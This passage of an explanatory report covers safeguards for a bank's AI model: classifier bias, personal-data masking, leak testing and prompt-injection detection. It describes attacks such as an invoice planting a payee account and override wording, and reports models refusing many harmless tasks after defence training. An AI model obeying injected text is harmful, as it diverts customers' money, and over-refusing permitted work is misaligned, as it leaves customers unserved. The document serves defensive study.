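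Those classifiers are older, but some newer tests have found the same problem. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite prompts for image generators in five dialects, then ran them through three text filters. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful prompts in African American English, detecting 26.9% of them compared with 30.0% in standard English. Random typos that altered the prompts by a similar amount didn't have the same effect, so Kim and colleagues attribute the differences to dialect. Retraining the open-source filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed its bias.

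Classifiers also misjudge messages about some groups more often than messages about others. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that two small language models flagged a sentence in which someone says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing.

Wang and Song (2026) applied the paired method to the classifiers themselves in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They gave four recent language models the same sentences about each of seven target groups, changing only the group. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. Yet one missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than identical sentences about other groups, and another 4.4 points more often. The models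 tended to explain the sentences they missed as personal dislike of an individual. Giving them a definition of hate speech that explicitly listed sex didn't close the gap.

Most of the differences in false positives disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. The differences had come from reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. Hartmann and colleagues' figure for sentences about Jewish people isn't based on identical sentences, so it may partly reflect the choice of examples. Even so, a service that flags 385 of 400 sentences has a problem.

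The bank should measure both false positives and false negatives for each group. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and found that a system can look fairest in the language it handles worst if only false positives are counted. A classifier that hardly ever flags anything in Arabic will rarely silence Arabic speakers, but it also won't protect them from abuse.

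### What a jailbreak that extracts a slur shows

Suppose a tester uses a role-play prompt to make the bank's assistant produce a racial slur. This is a failure of refusal training and could embarrass the bank, but it shows only that the model can produce the word when someone tries to make it do so. Ordinary customers don't send such prompts, and the test doesn't compare how the assistant treats different customers. The attack success rate, which is the share of such attacks that succeed, measures how easily people can extract slurs, not whether Lakisha gets the same rating as Emily.

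Artificial tests that do compare groups can also be poor guides to ordinary use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, measured gender stereotypes about occupations in seven models, using both short artificial tests and realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories. The model that was least biased on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than would be expected by chance.

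Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, showed very different biases in two tests. *Silenced Biases* (2025) made it choose which of ten groups best fitted descriptions such as "most likely to be a terrorist", a kind of question models normally refuse. In the worst cases, it chose one group eight or nine times as often as it would have if it had chosen evenly, and its harmful answers included naming Black people as the most likely to reoffend. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, the same model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest such gap among the fourteen models.

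## Screening for personal data and testing for leaks

Validators are better suited to detecting personal data than unequal treatment, because a card number appears in the message itself. A validator can stop customers from sharing more about themselves than the assistant needs. It is much less useful for stopping the assistant from revealing facts about someone else, since the message that prompts this may contain no personal data.

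### How detectors find personal data

Most detectors combine several methods. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, is a convenient example because many researchers have tested it. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, it finds card numbers by looking for 12 to 19 digits and then applying a checksum, an arithmetic test that valid numbers pass. Card checksums usually use the Luhn formula, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any doubled digit above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of ten. The well-known test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes.

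Changing any one digit of a valid card number makes it fail the checksum, but about one random number in ten passes. If the bank used random sixteen-digit reference numbers, a detector that checked only length and checksum would mistake about a tenth of them for card numbers.

Other numbers have no checksum. A US bank account number is any 8 to 17 digits, so Presidio also checks the surrounding words. It gives each match a confidence score, but *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that these scores are rule-of-thumb weights. A pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum, and a score of 0.85 doesn't mean the match has an 85% chance of being right.

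Context can also override the checksum. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) ignore a card-like number if it is described as an order number, and flag a number described as a card number even if it fails the checksum. That seems right for the bank, since a customer who mistypes one digit has still revealed the other fifteen.

Names don't follow a pattern, so detectors find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that name people, places or organisations. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested what this adds to pattern matching, using 100 invented CVs containing 900 items of personal data. Pattern matching and a search for the applicant's own name caught 800 items but missed every referee's name. Adding a recognition model caught all 900, and the fastest version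 took about 13 milliseconds per CV. The test was easy because the CVs had one layout and only five referees' names. Even so, the recognition model tended to mistake "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, and the researchers had to add a list of words to ignore.

### Masking and restoring one message

Suppose a bank customer types: "I'm Grace Okoro. Tom Reed's shop charged my card, 4111 1111 1111 1111, twice. Email me at grace@example.com." The detector returns the type and position of the two names, the card number and the email address. It can find Grace's name by exact search, because she has logged in and the bank already knows it, but it needs named-entity recognition to find Tom's.

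The software then replaces each item with a numbered placeholder, so the model receives: "I'm PERSON_1. PERSON_2's shop charged my card, CARD_1, twice. Email me at EMAIL_1." The numbers let the model distinguish Grace from Tom, which it couldn't do if both names became "REDACTED". But in the scheme that Yashwant and colleagues used, a full name and a first name get different placeholders, so if Grace signs off with just her first name, the model may treat her as a third person.

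The model might answer that it has opened a dispute for PERSON_1 and will write to EMAIL_1. The software puts the real values back before Grace sees this answer. If the model calls the payments system to look up CARD_1, the software has to restore the card number in that call too.

Restoration works only if the bank has kept the original values or transformed them reversibly. Microsoft gives encryption as an example of a reversible operation. The bank must then protect the table of original values or the encryption key. It also has to consider where detection happens. *SurrogateShield* (2026) notes that cloud detection services receive the text the customer wants to protect, so it does all its detection locally. It also replaces real values with realistic substitutes instead of placeholders.

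### Accuracy by type, format and language

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) put invented personal data into 100 tidy English examples and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or words from another language. They compared Presidio with other detectors, including Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal data. Every row below except the last shows detection rates.

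| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| All types | 89.3% | 78.0% | 91.7% | 78.7% |
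| Precision, all types | 75.5% | 74.4% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

Some of these misses would do no harm. Qwen often labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers, and it marked towns as part of a longer street address. The bank would mask the text either way. But Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found if the detector marked any part of it, and masking half a phone number does little to protect it.

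The messy examples contained about four items each. If a detector finds each item with a probability of 78% and its misses are independent, it finds all four in only about 37% of messages (0.78⁴) and leaves at least one exposed in the other 63%.

OpenAI tested its own detector, Privacy Filter, on a wider range of text. The rows below come from several sets of synthetic examples in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026).

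| Text | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number, after words saying what it is | 91.9% | 99.3% |
| Phone number alone | 31.8% | 92.2% |
| Account number, after words saying what it is | 100% | 89.4% |
| Account number alone | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Portuguese | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Hindi | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Hausa | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| Digits written as words | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| "At" and "dot" spelled out in addresses | 97.6% | 56.1% |
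| Letters spelled in the phonetic alphabet | 69.4% | 27.3% |

Phone numbers are a particular problem for chatbots. If the assistant asks for one, the customer will probably reply with only digits. A validator that sees only that reply lacks the clue that the digits are a phone number, so it should also get the assistant's question. Precision is low for the phonetic alphabet because Charlie and Oscar are also names.

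Results for other languages vary with the detector. Hsu and Berlin limited false positives for each type of data to 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. Their own detector then found at least 96.9% of card, Social Security and tax numbers in six European languages, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors in 25 languages. Two large general models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, led in every language and Presidio came last. Presidio found only 2% of partial items, such as the last four digits of an identity number, while Claude found 84%. For the most sensitive items, which included religion, health and dates of birth, Presidio found 7% and Claude found 77%.

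The definition of personal data can matter more than the detector. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92.3% of the Social Security numbers in one collection when scored against their labels, but the same output scored 23.7% against the original labels. The original labels included many codes that nothing in the text identified, such as a passport number in a reminder to bring "your YV9022888". Presidio's detection rate was only 13% in *PIIBench* (2026), where the most common label was a kind of financial entity that it never found.

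A high score on a public benchmark may not carry over to the bank. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the released model on synthetic text from several fields and counted an item as found only if the model marked it exactly. The model found 84.1% of the items in English customer-support messages, with a precision of 46.2%. In English financial documents it found only 49.0%, partly because the labels there included things like employers' names, and its precision was 63.8%. The bank has to decide what it wants to mask before it measures error rates on its own messages.

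### Four ways to expose personal data

Finding personal data in messages deals with only one of the ways it can reach the wrong people.

| Event | Example at the bank | What an input validator can see |
|---|---|---|
| A customer discloses her own data | Grace pastes in her card number | The number, before the model receives it |
| The model repeats its training data | Someone requests a sample letter and gets a real person's address | Only the harmless request |
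| The assistant reveals data from a connected database or another session | It names customers who are behind on their mortgages | Only the question, unless the bank also screens what the database returns |
| The model infers a fact nobody stated | It concludes from questions about joint accounts and solicitors' fees that a customer is divorcing | The clues, which needn't include any identifier |

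A personal data detector should pass the question "Which customers missed a mortgage payment last month?" because it contains no name, number or address. Even a question that doesn't ask for personal data can retrieve it. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), someone asks for the dates of a golf championship, and the search component fetches an email that also contains several email addresses, a street address, and phone and fax numbers. The normal answer gives only the dates, but the model has also received the contact details.

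An output check can detect an account number in an answer, but it needs the customer's identity to determine whether the number belongs to them or to someone else. It would be safer for the database to return only records that the logged-in customer may see, so that the model never receives the others. This would also limit what an attacker could get through prompt injection.

Checking the answer for identifiers can also miss leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that private facts in a model's context, the text it is given, subtly change its answers to unrelated requests. A classifier could infer facts such as health conditions from these answers, and an attacking model trained for the purpose recovered complete Social Security numbers from a realistic agent. The leak persisted even when the model correctly refused to state the secret, and more capable models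 leaked more.

### Testing for leaks

#### Planted records

The simplest test is to plant a marker, an invented record that exists nowhere else. The bank could create a fictitious customer with a unique account number, log in as a different customer, and try to get the assistant to reveal the number. If the number appears in an answer, there has been a leak, since the assistant could not have guessed it.

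*MultiTrust* (2024) used this method on models that accept images. Its testers put invented passwords, card numbers and other secrets into the chat history, told the model to keep them private, and then asked for them. The models leaked more when an image showed the secrets themselves than when it showed only the kind of secret. A bank that accepts uploaded invoices should therefore plant some markers in images.

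Testers can also plant markers in training data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, for instance, adds fictional people's details to training conversations to study whether those details can be reconstructed.

A search for the marker misses leaks that don't repeat it. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) notes that carefully worded questions can reveal whether a particular document is in a connected store. If the bank keeps a folder of debt-collection letters, a model that confirms there is one about Tom Reed reveals that he has probably fallen behind on a debt, even if it quotes nothing from the letter.

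#### Extracting training data

The bank can't plant markers in a model that another company has already trained. Researchers instead try to make such a model reproduce real text from its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text and selected passages that GPT-2 rated as unusually likely relative to other measures, such as a second model's rating. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.

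Carlini and colleagues call a passage k-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it and it appears in at most k training documents. A low k is more worrying, because a model has to learn common phrases to write at all, but it doesn't have to learn a phone number from a single web page. Their 600 copies came from passages they had selected as the most suspicious, so the result doesn't mean that a third of GPT-2's ordinary output was copied. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later got memorised training data out of ChatGPT. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), studies have found more memorisation with rare or duplicated text, larger models and longer prompts.

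Some apparent memorisation of personal data is really guesswork. A model that sees a person's name and employer can often work out the email address without having seen it before. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, therefore measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

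Luo and colleagues gave older multilingual models the text that preceded real email addresses and phone numbers in their training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The researchers also measured overlap, the fraction of the correct answer that already appeared as an unbroken run in the prompt. If the prompt includes the fax number 555-0123 and the phone number is 555-0124, the shared run is six of the seven digits, an overlap of 0.86. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only cases with low overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in all 32 languages.

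This doesn't undo the GPT-2 result, which rests on exact matches with the training data rather than on completing a revealing prompt. It does mean that an extraction test needs a control, such as trying the same prompts for people who weren't in the training data. A correct guess still reveals a person's address, but the bank would need a different remedy, because removing her from the training data wouldn't prevent the guess.

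Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that memorisation gets too much attention. They reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in AI and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct exposure. Less than 8% covered leaks by AI agents, inferring personal details, or gathering scattered facts about a person, which they consider more pressing. They are probably right in the case of a bank whose assistant can query customer records.

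#### Whether a disclosure suits its context

The contact details that GPT-2 reproduced were already public, because their owner had posted them online for a software project. The problem was that they appeared in a different setting. Under the principle that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Markers and extraction tests are instead based on the idea that personal data should stay hidden.

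To test this at the bank, the testers could keep the data the same and change who receives it. The assistant should tell Grace her balance when she is alone in the chat, but not when her landlord has joined to discuss a deposit. *MuPPET* (2026) is a benchmark for conversations with several people present. These tests are harder to score than tests that use a planted marker, because the judge has to decide what is appropriate, and reasonable people may disagree. If the score only counted leaked items, an assistant that refused to tell Grace her own balance would get the best mark.

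### Arguments for and against masking

The main argument for masking is that a message can end up in several places. Yashwant and colleagues point out that the model's provider, the application's logs and engineers' debugging records may all get a copy. If the bank masks the message first, those copies contain placeholders instead of personal data. This protects customers even from failures unrelated to the model, such as the exposure of more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok through public links, which Mireshghallah and Li mention.

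Masking also gives the bank evidence of care to show a regulator, including a record of what it removed and a detection rate measured on the bank's own messages. This evidence does not prove compliance. De Bourcy and colleagues say that Privacy Filter guarantees neither anonymity nor compliance, and recommend keeping human review for sensitive work such as finance.

One objection to masking is that it makes answers worse. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered 50 requests with and without masking, and a judge model preferred the answer to the unmasked version 78% of the time. With a different judge and 20 requests, the figure was 75%. *Redakto* (2026) found that masking did not substantially reduce the usefulness of most texts. Both results can be true, because a judge that has to pick a winner may prefer the unmasked answer nearly every time even if it is only slightly better.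 It would be more useful for the bank to count how many masked requests the assistant fails to resolve.

The other objection is that people can remain identifiable after their names are replaced. Labeling someone "PERSON_1, the only vet on the island" does little to hide their identity. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) treats unusual combinations of research methods and instruments as identifying, because someone could search for them on the web.

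*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to rate the privacy risk of 555 legal documents. Masking the 1,612 direct identifiers, such as names, improved the average rating by 0.34 points. Masking the 19,197 indirect identifiers as well improved it by 1.86 points and raised the share of documents rated harmless from 25.2% to 84.1%. The ratings come from a model, and nobody tried to identify the people in the documents, but they suggest that a filter for names and numbers leaves much of the risk in place.

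Removing every revealing detail would protect customers better, but it would also remove more of the information the assistant needs. *PII-Bench* (2025) therefore tests whether a system can identify which personal data a question depends on, so that it can mask the rest. To handle Grace's dispute, the model needs the fact that a shop charged one card twice, but not her name or the card number. If she asks whether she is old enough to open a pension account, it needs her age.

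## Detecting prompt injection

A card number looks much the same wherever it appears, so a detector can find it without knowing who wrote it or why. An instruction to pay a certain account is harder to judge, because the assistant should follow it if the customer typed it but not if a fraudster planted it in an invoice, and the words may be identical in both cases.

### One stream of text

The bank's software joins the system prompt, the customer's message and any documents into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, and nothing in that process marks which tokens are commands and which are material to work on.

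In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, its technical director David C contrasts language models with databases. A program can use a parameterised query to send a database its command and its data separately, and the database never executes the data, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can put tags around untrusted text or train the model to prioritise the developers' instructions, but the tags are only more tokens, and the training only makes an injection less likely to succeed. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection does.

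### Direct and indirect injection

A direct injection is in the user's own message, while an indirect one is in outside content, such as the invoice that diverts a customer's payment. A check on the customer's message can't catch the instruction in the invoice, because of the order of events:

1. The customer uploads the invoice and types "Please pay this." The validator checks those three words and passes them.
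2. The model calls a tool that opens the file.
3. The tool returns the invoice's text, including the fraudster's instruction, and the software adds it to the model's sequence.
4. The model fills in the payment form with the fraudster's account number.

The validator screened the message before the instruction arrived, so a more accurate validator would have passed the message too. David C gives a similar example from recruitment, in which the recruiter's request is innocent but an applicant has hidden text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview.

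The bank therefore has to run a detector on whatever the tool returns, as Anthropic advises. This is harder than screening customers' messages, because documents contain many legitimate instructions. A genuine invoice includes instructions to pay by a certain date, quote a reference number and ignore the request if payment has already been made.

### Training an injection detector

Most injection detectors are small classifiers. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Protect AI's model and PIGuard, an open-source detector from academic researchers, both build on DeBERTa, a language model that turns a passage into numbers instead of writing a reply. Developers add a layer that converts those numbers into a probability of injection, then train the model on labelled examples.

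Meta and Protect AI published their prompt injection detectors but not the training data, according to *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). Li and Liu therefore assembled their own data to train a detector, PIGuard, which they first called InjecGuard. They collected 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Attacks in some formats were rare, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 of the injections in 17 formats, including emails, spreadsheets and web pages.

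PIGuard processes at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, so a fraudster can avoid detection by putting the instruction on page three. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) suggests splitting long inputs into pieces and checking each one, but every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless document. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-piece documents.

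### Suspicious form and harmful purpose

A detector can learn what attacks tend to look like, such as commands to disregard earlier text, and what attackers tend to want, such as money or weapons. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares Prompt Guard 2, which is meant to recognise attacks on models, with Llama Guard, which is meant to recognise harmful content. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that each one flagged.

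| Kind of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreak | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempt to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompt | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard caught almost every openly harmful request but few attempts to extract hidden information, such as a password in the system prompt. Such attempts need not mention anything harmful. Prompt Guard 2 caught all of the extraction attempts. The two tools each caught fewer than 40% of indirect injections, and Protect AI's detector caught only 8%.

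In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested what prompt injection detectors respond to by adding one instruction to the end of ordinary emails and tables. Some instructions introduced scams or misinformation, while others only changed how the model would answer, for instance by making it reply in emoji or in another language. Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 tended to miss the second kind. Biswas then varied the instruction's wording and position separately. Harmful wording raised the detectors' scores. Placing an instruction inside a document, which is what makes it an indirect injection, didn't raise the score and sometimes lowered it.

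This doesn't fully agree with Fomin's finding that Protect AI's detector flagged none of the openly harmful requests. Perhaps the detector reacts to phrases typical of scams rather than to harm in general. Either way, a planted line that politely gives a new account number has neither the form nor the content that these detectors flag.

The attacks that the detectors missed had an average score of about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, across every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to measure. The bank therefore couldn't find them by logging messages that score just below the threshold. Biswas also ran the injections against two small open models, and the detectors had let through most of the ones that worked.

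### Over-defence

Li and Liu use the term over-defence for the opposite error, in which a detector flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Their examples include "ignore" and "cancel", and a bank's customers often have ordinary reasons to write "cancel".

Researchers built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They ranked words by frequency, once for injections and once for harmless prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher in the injections. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, a third containing one of the remaining words, a third two and a third three. The researchers checked the texts by hand.

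The first column of results below converts Li and Liu's accuracy figures into numbers of texts. The other two come from separate benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged, of 339 | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 336 | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI | 147 | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| PIGuard | 43 | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 9.2% | 79.1% |
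| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 4.8% | 28.3% |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 gets a nearly perfect score, but it missed more than 70% of the attacks in tests that included them.

To reduce over-defence, PIGuard starts with a trained detector. The researchers ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an injection, so any token the detector flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens, added the texts to the training data and trained a new detector from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and detection of attacks rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the old detector on the new texts raised NotInject accuracy to only 68.1%.

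The later conference paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a 30.4% gain over the best existing model. This appears to be a relative gain, since the corresponding averages over the three kinds of test in the 2024 version were 83.5% and 63.8%, a difference of about 20 points. PIGuard's results on NotInject may also be inflated. None of the NotInject texts were in the training data, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both them and the remedial training texts from the same prompt. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard* gives a lower false positive rate on NotInject, 8.4%, but marks the result as possibly contaminated.

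PIGuard still flagged 14.3% of the other harmless texts. At that rate, it would flag about 142,000 of the bank's 999,000 harmless messages. The benchmarks' harmless prompts are probably harder to classify than questions about overdraft fees, so the real number should be lower, but the bank would have to measure it.

Meta's redesign of Prompt Guard replaced false alarms with missed attacks in Datta and Rajasekar's tests on 125 texts from a benchmark of indirect injections. The first version flagged every text, including all 58 harmless ones. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none of the harmless texts and only one of the 67 attacks.

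Training the main model to resist injection can also cause over-defence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that adding a single token typical of attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. Moving a harmless task to the end of the prompt raised its refusal rate from below 10% to as much as 90%. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a similar problem in a current model, Claude Fable 5, which refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, bank and travel agency, with no injection present. The setting comes from a well-known injection benchmark, and they suspect that the model associated it with attacks.

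### Separate labels for injection, jailbreak and toxicity

A single "malicious" label gives the bank little basis for deciding how to respond. The bank may want to restrict a customer's account if she is trying to jailbreak the assistant. But if her invoice contains an injection, she is the victim and needs a warning, and if she is swearing about a late payment, she needs to talk to a member of staff.

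Datta and Rajasekar, of the security company Javelin, trained detectors to make these distinctions. Their most elaborate design, Raudra, has a shared language model with two classifiers on top, one for jailbreaks and one for injections. Each classifier learns its own weighting of the tokens. A text can receive either label, both or neither, and text that is merely toxic should receive neither.

Some evidence suggests that Raudra doesn't flag text merely for being toxic. On ToxicChat, Datta and Rajasekar's preferred version of Raudra flagged 1.1% of non-jailbreak prompts and missed 3.4% of jailbreaks. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic and only 2% are jailbreaks, so a detector that confused the two would have flagged several times as many non-jailbreaks. But the tests don't show whether Raudra can tell injections from jailbreaks. Most of the benchmarks don't distinguish them, so Datta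 and Rajasekar merged both into one "malicious" class before scoring.

The labels are also disputable. Datta and Rajasekar complain that a public dataset includes, as a jailbreak, a request for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment. The request also tells the model to override all previous requests, so it is a jailbreak attempt if judged by its form but not if judged by its purpose. A classifier trained on labels that follow both standards will learn some mixture of the two.

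### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Developers usually test a detector by pooling several datasets, training on most of the examples and testing on the rest, so the test examples are new but come from the same sources as the training data. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. The 18 datasets held about 105,000 prompts in total. The classifiers read a model's internal activity as it processed each prompt.

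With Llama 3.1 8B as that model, the usual method gave an AUROC of 0.996, meaning that the classifier scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. On datasets left out of training, the figure was 0.912. The share of pairs in the wrong order thus rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, or 22 times as many. Accuracy fell by very different amounts from one dataset to another. (The two columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset.)

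| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training data | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gap probably arises because the classifiers partly learned to recognise datasets. Seven of the 18 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so identifying a prompt's source often reveals whether it is an attack. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. One of the harmless datasets consists of business emails from Enron, and a detector that has learned to treat business emails as harmless is of little use against a fraudster who writes them. However, removing the most suspicious features barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim to have proved the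 cause. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

The bank also could not predict which attacks a detector would miss. Classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one held-out set of attacks on AI agents, while those built on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

A general model can serve as the detector without further training, but its reliability is uncertain. When Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge prompts, it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the wording of the request. With the wording that reached 93%, the model also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in one dataset.

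### Why the text can't settle the question

Suppose an invoice from a regular supplier says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. That may be true, or a fraudster may have written it. The detector receives the same text either way, so it has to return the same verdict, and more training data won't change that.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity from flows of information to actions. It argues that whether an AI agent should act on a request depends on who made it, whom it affects and what the user has authorised. An attacker can make an improper action seem proper by making a false claim about any of these.

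If an honest situation and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent, it acts with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

The argument assumes that the agent can't check. If the bank phones the supplier on a number it already has, the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and say their proof doesn't show that such pairs of situations will always exist. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which seems plausible, since asking a person is one of the main ways to check.

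Another test of detectors used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 for identifying the claims of authority, and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

Those results are weaker evidence than the argument itself. Neither detector was built for the task, and someone could probably train a classifier to spot claims of authority, but it would flag the true claims along with the false ones. Whether a reply was appropriate depended on the user's request, which the detectors never received. The user had authorised replies to both emails if they had asked the assistant to confirm receipt, but to neither if they had asked only for a summary.

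### The case for using detectors anyway

A detector can be useful even if it misses some attacks. PIGuard took about 15 milliseconds per text in Li and Liu's tests, compared with nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o. According to Mozilla.ai's page, PIGuard caught 95.5% of prompts from Gandalf, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a model. Prompt Guard 2 caught every such attempt in Fomin's tests while flagging only 0.4% of harmless prompts. Such detectors will often stop an attacker who copies a well-known prompt, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks show that an attacker who keeps revising can get through.

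David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and warns against any product that claims to "stop" injection. But he recommends logging and monitoring, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures can serve as a warning. A detector's flags could be useful in the same way, even if it misses the attack that finally works.

Even a detector that needs little computation can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. AgentDojo, the benchmark whose tasks Claude Fable 5 often refused, gives an agent ordinary jobs and plants injections in the data it reads. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, under attack, completed 60.9% of the benchmark's tasks without any defence but only 32.0% with an injection detector. In the banking tasks, the figure fell from 78.2% to 34.5%. Presumably the detector often withheld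 the document that the agent needed. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text raised overall completion to 69.9%.

### Limiting what injected text can do

David C recommends designing the system on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks they should restrict its powers with conventional software. He endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, the sender of an invoice has no right to move money out of a customer's account, so a bank's assistant shouldn't have that power while it reads the invoice. If the bank can't tolerate the remaining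 risk, David C says, the task may not suit a language model.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes using the kernel, the core of the operating system, to restrict which functions an agent can call. The model's prompt lists every function, but the kernel allows the agent to call only those it has rights to. An attacker who gained full control of the agent would face the same limits. This works well for an assistant that only answers questions, but a bank's assistant that pays invoices needs the payment function, so the bank also has to control how the assistant uses it.

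#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a system for this called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops an earlier idea of Willison's, which is to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts. For a request to pay an invoice, they would work roughly like this:

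1. A planning model receives the customer's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program: open the file, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the invoice's text in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
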